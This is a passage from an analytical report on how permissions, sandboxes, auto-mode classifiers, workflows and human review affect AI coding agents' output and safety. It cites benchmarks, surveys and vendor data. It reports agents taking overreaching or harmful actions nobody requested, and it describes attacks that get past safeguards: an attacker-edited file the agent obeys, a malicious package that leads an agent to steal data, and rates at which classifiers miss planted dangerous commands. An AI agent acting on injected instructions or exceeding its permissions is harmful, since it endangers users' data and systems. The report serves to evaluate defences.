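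Two of the comparisons above come close to separating these causes, because each changes how a limit makes decisions but keeps the agent and tasks the same. KAIROS's strict version lowered task completion by 40 percentage points, and holding doubtful actions recovered the whole loss. In the CT0 test, the better guard recovered nine of the ten lost tasks. Neither improvement let more attacks through. Poor fit therefore accounted for at least nine-tenths of the loss in these tests, though the CT0 test had only 32 tasks. Jing's six denials and Cursor's retries support the same conclusion.

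When access limits fit the task better, the better designs reduce useful work by between zero and about 8 percentage points. NOMOS, at the upper end, stopped every attack but lost four of 48 runs. Developers choose which results to publish, so an ordinary team will probably lose more than this at first.

Access limits could also block more useful work when tasks are less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require them to change course. Undefended GPT-4o finished about half the tasks under attack on both AgentDyn and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, most defences kept completion above 50%, and the best reached about 80%. On AgentDyn, every defence that used GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and the best defence with any model reached only 53.4%. Limits that rely on predicting what an agent will need are likely to do worst on such tasks.

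A low rate of blocked actions also does not prove that the limits fit the work. In *LivePI* (2026), policy rules blocked 0.11% of actions during ordinary tasks and sent 0.89% for review. But the rules did not cover many of the tools those tasks used, so they had little to block.

Better engineering can't recover all of the work that access limits block. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions exactly. If an attacker can edit the file, no limit can stop the agent from obeying the attacker without also stopping the task. The user has to decide whether to trust the file.

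## Whether fixed workflows outperform free-running agents

Workflow limits prescribe some of the steps an agent takes, while access limits leave it free to choose its own. Some teams also prescribe how the finished code must be organized. Developers who expect such structure to become obsolete think it limits better models, while others find that agents lose track of the task without it.

### Software repair in 2024

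Much of the early evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code and must write a patch that fixes the problem.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let the model work in a free loop but gave it special commands for searching the project, viewing files, editing code and running tests. Their agent solved 12.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, far more than earlier models that could not interact with the code. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the commands from that of the loop, but Yang and colleagues report that the commands themselves significantly improved the agent's ability to edit code and navigate a project.

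*Agentless* (2024) removed the loop. Ordinary software decides what happens next, and the model only fills in each stage:

1. **Localisation.** The model picks out suspicious files, then narrows them down to particular classes, functions or lines.
2. **Repair.** It writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. **Validation.** It writes tests that try to reproduce the bug. The software runs the best of these along with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the top one.

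*SWE-MILE* (2026), a later paper on training coding agents, describes the results as competitive with those of free agents. But a fixed sequence can leave the model without information it needs. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless searches for the bug using only the issue description, which sometimes contains little more than an error message. PatchPilot keeps the three-step search, which it describes as more stable and efficient than asking the model for the faulty line directly, but adds tools for exploring the code and a step for reviewing the search results.

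### What general-purpose agents have done since

Free agents have since needed less help. mini-SWE-agent drops the special commands and gives the model only a general-purpose shell. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents seven tools, including a shell, a file editor and a way to run tests. Across eight models, these agents solved an average of 52% of a 20-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. The tasks differ from those behind the 12.5%, and the models were much better, so the rise shows only that a free agent no longer needs special commands to do well.

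General-purpose agents also take on far larger jobs. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000.

Fixed pipelines remain useful for isolating one skill. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) evaluated a model on software repair with a simplified version of Agentless, a fixed pipeline, so that the model did not have to plan its own actions and could devote more of its reasoning to the patch.

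### Thirty security challenges

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, used 30 security challenges on practice websites to compare three GPT-5 designs with different amounts of structure. In the simplest, one agent did everything. The second added an evaluator, a model that could send a proposed action back for revision before it ran. The most structured also had a planner, which explored the site and wrote a plan for the others to follow. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code, which organises its own work, with Claude Opus 4.5.

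| Design | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| Agent and evaluator | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| Planner, agent and evaluator | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |
| Claude Code | 45.5 | $1.26 | 4.7 minutes |

All four solved 19 challenges. Compared with the single agent, the full structure cut steps by 24% and cost by 34%, but it took 2.7 times as long. The planner and evaluator ran on every challenge, even simple ones. The step counts exclude the evaluator's calls. Claude Code took the most steps but finished soonest, so step counts are a poor guide to working time.

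The structured designs saved steps mainly on challenges they failed. Successful runs took about 11 steps under all three GPT-5 designs. When failing, the single agent tended to pursue one plausible but irrelevant idea after another. The version with a planner gave up after an average of about 40 of its 50 allowed steps, once it found that its plan was wrong.

### Why deployed agents take so few steps

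Companies that deploy agents mostly choose structured workflows. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had built 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams, between April and November 2025. Of the 60 systems for which respondents reported the number of steps, 68% took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

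In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow its team had set in advance. One such agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks, but it decides how to do each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

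The teams knowingly gave up some capability to make their agents more reliable. Coding agents can check their work quickly by running tests, but most other agents can't. If an AI agent handling insurance makes a mistake, the team may not find out until the company loses money or a patient's approval is late.

Long runs are risky because mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that the agent doesn't notice, a 10-step run has an 82% chance of avoiding such mistakes, but a 50-step run has only a 36% chance. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but this means interrupting a 50-step run five times.

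The interruptions matter little to many of these teams. About two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewees cared about how their agents compared with people doing the job by hand, rather than with freer agents, and they said that agents working at that pace still did ten times better than people.

Pan and colleagues found their respondents largely through events and professional contacts, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. The survey also predates today's models. It is good evidence of what careful teams chose in 2025, but it doesn't show whether freer agents would have finished more work.

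### How errors spread between agents

A team that splits a job among several agents has to decide who, if anyone, coordinates them. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The five arrangements were:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the software simply joined together
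- agents under a central coordinator that checked their work
- agents that debated as equals
- a mixture of coordination and debate

On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

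On a planning task in Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 28% for a team with a coordinator and 17% for a team of independent agents. The single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although finding the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory.

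Central coordination did catch errors. Independent agents left out something already established 24.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% for coordinated teams. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%.

Kim and colleagues also used the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work such failures caused. Taking a single agent as 1, they put independent agents at 17.2 and coordinated teams at 4.4. Failure rates differed much less: independent agents failed 63% of tasks, while single agents and coordinated teams each failed about 54%. Once the researchers controlled for other features of each design, the extra work had no significant effect on success. A coordinator therefore seems to fix problems caused by splitting the work, so it is worth having only if the job benefits from being split.

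### OpenAI's rules for code structure

OpenAI prescribes the form of the result more than the steps agents take to reach it. In *Harness engineering* (2026), OpenAI engineer Lopopolo describes five months of building an internal product entirely with Codex. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day.

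The code in each part of the product must fit into fixed layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. If an agent makes two layers depend on each other, an automated check rejects the change. The team wrote error messages that explain how to fix the problem, so the agent can usually continue without asking anyone. Other rules cover file sizes, naming and logging. Agents choose their own methods within these rules. For example, they must check the format of incoming data but can use any library to do it.

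Lopopolo says that a company would normally put off such strict rules until it had hundreds of engineers, but that agents need them early because they copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. It then wrote its standards into the project and had agents regularly look for violations, which produced small repairs, most of which people could review in under a minute.

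The same team removed much of the waiting. Few checks block a merge, human review is optional, and when a test fails unpredictably, the agents often rerun it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce work much faster than people can read it, but says this approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The approach would also suit an internal product better than a payments system.

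Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Nobody built the same product without the layer rules, so it's unclear how much the rules contributed. OpenAI also sells Codex. Lopopolo concedes that the team doesn't yet know how well the code will stay coherent over several years.

### Cursor's coordination roles

Cursor's engineers first ran their agents with very little structure. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would take the same task. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. When Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler mechanism, the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe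 changes.

Cursor then divided the roles between planners, which split the goal into tasks, and workers, which completed them without coordinating with one another. This arrangement could keep hundreds of agents busy, but two other controls caused new delays. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that an agent called the integrator, meant to check and merge everyone's work, became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to go through it. Requiring error-free code before every commit (a saved set of changes) was just as bad, because one typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor removed both controls and accepted a small, steady number of errors, which an agent could clean up before a release.

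The integrator held up work just as overloaded human reviewers do. If 100 workers each finish three changes an hour, they produce 300. An integrator that needs a minute for each change can handle only 60 an hour, so the 100 workers would get no more done than 20 would. If it handled only conflicts, and 5% of changes conflicted, it would be busy for 15 minutes an hour.

Agents working under this system wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week, though Fortune (2026) judged such swarms not ready for business use. Willison quotes a Cursor engineer saying at the time that most commits had no conflicts because the harness divided the tasks so well.

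That confidence did not last. In July, Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers settle conflicts badly, tending either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. Cursor's new harness sends conflicts to a neutral agent, which resembles the old integrator but acts only when two changes clash. Planners record their decisions in shared documents, and an automatic check ties the code to those decisions. If a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent splits it.

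Cursor tested the old and new harnesses with the same models and time limit. In each test, the agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new harness passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

The contrast was sharpest with the model Grok 4.5. Under the old harness, its agents made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new harness's rate, and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused the run. Under the new harness, they had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests, so the higher commit rate did not indicate the better system.

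This is better evidence than either company's earlier account because the models and task stayed the same. But Cursor changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. It also tested only four combinations of models, on a product it sells.

The results don't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that teams often do no better than one agent. Kim and colleagues' trials averaged 4,800 tokens, while The Decoder reports that even the smallest of these SQLite runs used 2.6 billion. A job that large has enough useful work for many agents at once, and no single agent could keep track of all of it.

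### Structure that keeps its value

Kim and colleagues' results give some support to the view that better models need less structure. Once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to lower the success rate. This pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and coding benchmark, but it was only suggestive under their strictest statistical test. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more types of task.

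Step caps also become too strict as agents make fewer mistakes. If the chance of an unnoticed mistake fell from 2% to 0.2% per step, an agent could take about 100 steps with the same overall risk it previously had over ten. A team that kept a ten-step cap would then interrupt the agent about ten times as often as needed to keep the risk at its old level.

A structure fitted closely to one model can also make it harder to switch to the next one. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept running old models because newer ones broke its workflow. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite test, but the model took emphatic wording in the prompts too literally and its agents ran out of control. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it went back to GPT-5.5.

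Rules about the result stay useful longer as agents improve. An agent can satisfy OpenAI's layer rules or pass a test suite in any way that works, and a more capable agent should need fewer attempts. Shared records of decisions should also stay useful, because even very capable planners may build the same component twice if neither knows what the other has decided.

Dividing work between planners and workers may also last, partly because it saves money. In Cursor's test, using Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and a cheaper model to do the work cost $1,339, while using GPT-5.5 for both cost $10,565 for similar quality. The saving will last as long as the best models cost much more than adequate ones.

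Pauses for human review should stay useful longest in jobs like the insurance approvals, where no test can detect the agent's mistakes. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but the team will still need a way to find the rest.

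## Whether limits save or cost working time

A developer can answer a permission prompt in seconds. A colleague's review may take a day, and approval from an outside board may take weeks. Researchers and vendors have published data on all three, but few have compared the same work with and without the limit.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic found in its earlier Claude Code data that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they approved 97%. Users now refuse about one prompt in 33, compared with about one in 14 before.

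A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would match the current approval rate but catch only 3% of the dangerous commands. To tell these two users apart, researchers have to plant dangerous commands and count the refusals, as Anthropic has since done with paid testers.

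The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is more suspicious, because the rate should have fallen as many of the people and commands most likely to raise it left the data. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in bypass mode, and many other users have written rules that approve commands in advance, which removes many routine commands from the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%. Another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. Since the approval rate rose anyway, either the models now propose fewer bad commands or people are paying less attention.

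The approval rate also helps to estimate how much time users spend per refusal. Suppose a prompt takes 15 seconds to answer and a plan takes three minutes to read. At a 3% refusal rate, users spend about eight minutes answering prompts for each command they refuse. They reject 39% of plans, so they also spend about eight minutes reading for each plan they reject. But rejecting a plan might save an hour of work in the wrong direction, whereas refusing a command usually stops a single action. Answering prompts is therefore a worse use of time than reading plans, unless some of the refused commands would have been very damaging.

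Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. The agent spends less time waiting, but the user still has to watch it. Anthropic warns that people find it harder to notice an agent going off track when they run several at once, or as an agent's commands become more ambitious.

### How far the alternatives reduce interruptions

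The companies that sell sandboxes and auto mode report that both cut interruptions substantially. The auto mode figure comes from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's site. The last column of the table converts each figure to the same scale, assuming the agents do the same work.

| Change | Reported effect | Work done between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, Anthropic's own staff | 84% fewer permission prompts | 6.3 times as much |
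| Sandbox, Cursor's users | Agents stop 40% less often | 1.7 times as much |
| Auto mode, Claude Code users | Claude works nine times longer between interruptions | 9 times as much |

Anthropic's and Cursor's sandbox figures may differ partly because the companies counted different things. Anthropic counted only permission prompts, while Cursor counted stops, which may include some that a sandbox cannot prevent, such as questions about the task. The ninefold figure compares auto mode with Claude Code's previous default, and people with long jobs may have been more likely to choose auto mode.

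A large cut in stops for sandboxed agents can be a modest cut across all of a company's users. Haugland reports that a third of Cursor's requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. If those requests would otherwise have stopped as often as the rest, the sandbox has reduced stops on these platforms by about 13%.

The timing of interruptions also matters, since one unanswered prompt can stall an agent all night. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

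Even Anthropic's showcase customers still approve some actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each action when an agent is working on production systems. Zhou reads each code review that Claude writes for him before it goes to a colleague. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three use auto mode for most of their other work, so they seem to object more to approving routine actions than to approval itself.

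### From fewer interruptions to more finished work

Anthropic's figure of about 25% more pull requests among auto mode users suggests that fewer interruptions lead to more output. A ninefold increase in the time between interruptions removes about 89% of them for the same amount of work. By the waiting formula, this would account for the full 25% only if people had previously spent about 22% of each task's time answering prompts. If they had spent 5%, output would rise by less than 5%.

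Auto mode could also raise output in ways the formula does not cover. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once, and he can leave tasks running overnight that he would not otherwise have started. So a gain of 25% is plausible, but Anthropic has not said how it calculated the figure, or whether it compared users' output with their own earlier output or with other people's.

That choice of comparison could matter more than auto mode itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where developers chose when to start using AI coding tools. Before they adopted the tools, early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. Comparing the two groups would have credited the tools with a difference that already existed, and Anthropic's 25% could contain a similar error.

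### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues avoided this error by comparing each developer's monthly output with that developer's own output before using AI. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

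The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 46% to AI. Most of it came gradually as developers used the tools more, and about 12% came when they first adopted them. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

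The extra pull requests don't appear to come from splitting ordinary work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. The share of pull requests that developers merged dropped from 91% to 85%, while the share that reversed earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly.

This study measured the effect of AI tools, not of removing a limit. But it shows how faster coding, which people hope to get by removing prompts, affects later stages of work. At this company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

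The company responded by relaxing human review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before because the total had grown so much, but the number no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

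Waiting times show that the company kept up because more changes skipped careful review, which had not become faster. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge climbed to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in 2026. For changes that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and remained around 73, compared with about 63 before the surge.

Whether this saved time in the long run depends on faults that may not have appeared yet. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with another new feature, and the rate of reversals held steady, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But neither measure would detect code that works today and takes twice as long to change next year. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, because it did not limit spending on them and had many new projects.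 In projects that began before 2022, AI adoption raised output by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant.

### From code to releases

A merged pull request may not reach users for weeks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

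For developers who had adopted all three, the effect shrank at every stage:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. How much extra code helps depends on how easily it can substitute for that effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, extra code is worthless without extra effort to review and combine it, while above 1, extra code can largely make up for a lack of effort. The data fit an elasticity of 0.25, which implies that human effort is very hard to replace.

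If one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by this factor:

growth = [θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives. The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, 2.8 times as many commits would raise the next stage's output by 24%, and an infinite number would raise it by only 26%.

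Suppose a team already makes 2.8 times as many commits as before, and dropping permission prompts raises that by another 25%. With the same θ, the next stage's output rises by less than 1%. If dropping prompts instead lets people put 10% more effort into the next stage, its output rises by about 9%. In this model, prompts reduce the final output mainly by using up people's attention, since the time agents spend waiting has little effect. A team that removes prompts and uses the time to start more agents may therefore gain much less than one that uses it to test and review what the agents have already produced.

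The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished work, because a team that releases monthly will make twelve releases a year even if it triples the work in each one. Demirer and colleagues also could not measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

Researchers looked for signs of benefit to users in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in the App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Faster coding has not yet produced a matching increase in software that people use.

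### Whether review becomes the main delay

In Demirer and colleagues' figures, much of the gain disappears after developers open pull requests, which is when review normally happens. Other work, such as testing and deciding when to release, also happens at that stage, so the drop alone does not prove that review is the bottleneck.

Waiting times provide more direct evidence. LinearB's *AI in software development*, which draws on 8.1 million pull requests, reports that reviewers take 17.6 hours to start reviewing those written by AI agents, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work. People merge 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days and 84.4% of unassisted ones. LinearB sells software for managing engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about such delays.

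The large gap in merge rates may be due more to who uses agents than to the agents themselves. When He and colleagues compared work by the same developer in the same month at one company, AI-written pull requests were merged about as often as others. In the same comparison, they still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, even after adjusting for size.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar effect in projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The median rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap. The clearest decline was among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. Other people reviewed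 about half of their pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use. The rate later fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout.

Data from He and colleagues suggest why review becomes less thorough. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge. With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests, that rate would cut the share receiving a written comment from 39% to about 19%, close to the actual 21%. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful reading and approved much of the rest without comment.

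Review therefore becomes the main limit on speed, at least for teams whose agents already write most of the code. If a team requires careful review of every change, the review queue will grow until agents have to slow down. Dropping that requirement lets changes move faster, but fewer people understand the code. Removing permission prompts solves neither problem, though it could give developers more time to read the code.

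### Approval by outside boards

Software companies faced a version of this choice long before AI agents. Many required each significant release to be approved by a senior manager or a change advisory board, a group from outside the team. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey report from Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, tested whether such approval made releases safer.

Respondents to DORA's survey whose organisations required formal outside approval for changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, low performers take months to get a finished change into production, and 46–60% of their changes fail. Elite performers take less than an hour, and fewer than 15% of their changes fail. DORA found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed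 changes.

One explanation is that slow approval makes teams put more changes into each release. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault. A team that releases ten changes a week will have a faulty release about 18% of the time. If a monthly board meeting makes it release forty at once, the chance rises to about 55%. The team writes the same number of faults, but when something breaks it has to search forty changes instead of ten. DORA's data supported the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases and more failures.

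These are correlations from a survey, and some of the causation could run the other way, since a company may set up a board after a series of bad releases. Banks and hospitals may also have both more boards and older systems that are harder to change. DORA's results are good evidence that boards fail to make risky organisations safe, but weaker evidence that abolishing a board would make an organisation faster.

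DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch faults early. It also advises teams to identify high-risk changes and examine them more closely. The board can then coordinate teams and advise on major business decisions. An approval process can also become faster without being removed. In the 2019 survey, respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

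That advice assumed colleagues had time to review each other's work, which agents have made less certain. The suggestion to sort changes by risk remains more useful. A team that can carefully read only a fifth of its changes should read those where a mistake could do the most damage, and use automated tests to accept or reject most of the rest.

DORA's later work suggests that such preparation determines how much a team gains from AI, which DORA describes as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that more than 80% of respondents believed AI had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that the results for heavier AI use were "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement". A later DORA report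 covers the financial return from AI-assisted development. According to *DORA 2026*, a blog post from the software vendor Kodus, that report tracks gains across the whole delivery process as well as individual productivity.

Boards also approve nearly everything, much as Claude Code's users do. An unofficial engineering reference site, sysdesign-wiki, cites a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) which found that boards at financial firms approved more than 90% of major changes, and that some rejected none in 2019. The site goes too far in concluding that such a board cannot be acting as a filter, because teams may prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them. But if so, a quicker check might have the same effect.

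The nearest measured example in public policy is the FCA's regulatory sandbox, which since 2016 has let selected firms test new financial products on real customers, within agreed limits and under supervision. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any rose by about half. This fits the idea that a limited trial can let work start sooner than full approval would. However, the study measured investment, not development time, and some of the benefit probably came from investors trusting firms that the regulator had examined, which doesn't apply to a coding agent's sandbox. A closer parallel is a company that lets a team try agents on a small live service before deciding whether to allow them elsewhere.

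## Whether limits reduce failures

A limit is worth its delay only if it prevents damage. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's comparison between people who answered permission prompts and the classifier that replaces those prompts in auto mode.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

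People blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that people approved. The classifier allowed 6 commands that people blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too.

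People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop among people fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Even early on, people missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts would solve only a small part of the problem.

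The artificial setting probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers had little reason to protect a project that belonged to nobody, and a developer who could lose a month's work would presumably read the commands more carefully. But even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

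The test may also have overstated the classifier's accuracy. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the same classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test, compared with 11% in this one. Anthropic sells the product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The company does not say who chose the commands, and a classifier will do well on commands that resemble its own rules. The tester study also does not report false denials, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

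Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool then steals the user's data. The download command would look like ordinary set-up to a classifier, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

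Outside testing has improved the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that some of the earlier misses happened because the classifier lacked information, not because it judged poorly.

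### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also reviewed real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

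These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the difference matters. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety system flags all the harmful sessions but also many harmless ones, the results could look like this:

| | Sessions | Harmful sessions | Flagged sessions | Harmful share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
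| Manual approval | 100,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 6.3% |
| Auto mode | 100,000 | 63 | 2,625 | 2.4% |

This example reproduces Anthropic's percentages exactly, even though the two modes in it are equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions could plausibly trigger more false alarms because they run longer and contain more actions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

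The users also chose their own mode. Some people keep manual approval because they work on production systems, where an agent can do more damage. That could explain part of the gap in serious harm, though it explains the gap in minor harm less convincingly.

A model used as the grader could also make the classifier's usual mistake of wrongly classifying an action as one the user had agreed to. It would then record the action as requested and leave the harm out of auto mode's total. People who approve commands by hand are less likely to share the grader's errors.

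The comparison may also be biased against auto mode. If auto mode sessions contain twice as much work, comparing by session understates auto mode's advantage per task. We can't tell which bias is larger without knowing the number of sessions and the amount of work in each. The review is some evidence that auto mode does not cause more harm in practice than manual approval, but it does not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by 60%.

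In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says the published data apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works when people use an agent to send email or organise files.

### Rules that fade in long conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following a developer's rules as a conversation grows. Twelve models worked through a simulated fault in a web application. In the second exchange of messages, each model read a file containing three requirements and five prohibitions. In a later exchange, Gamage asked for a detailed report and checked it against all eight rules.

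The table gives some of the results for Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |

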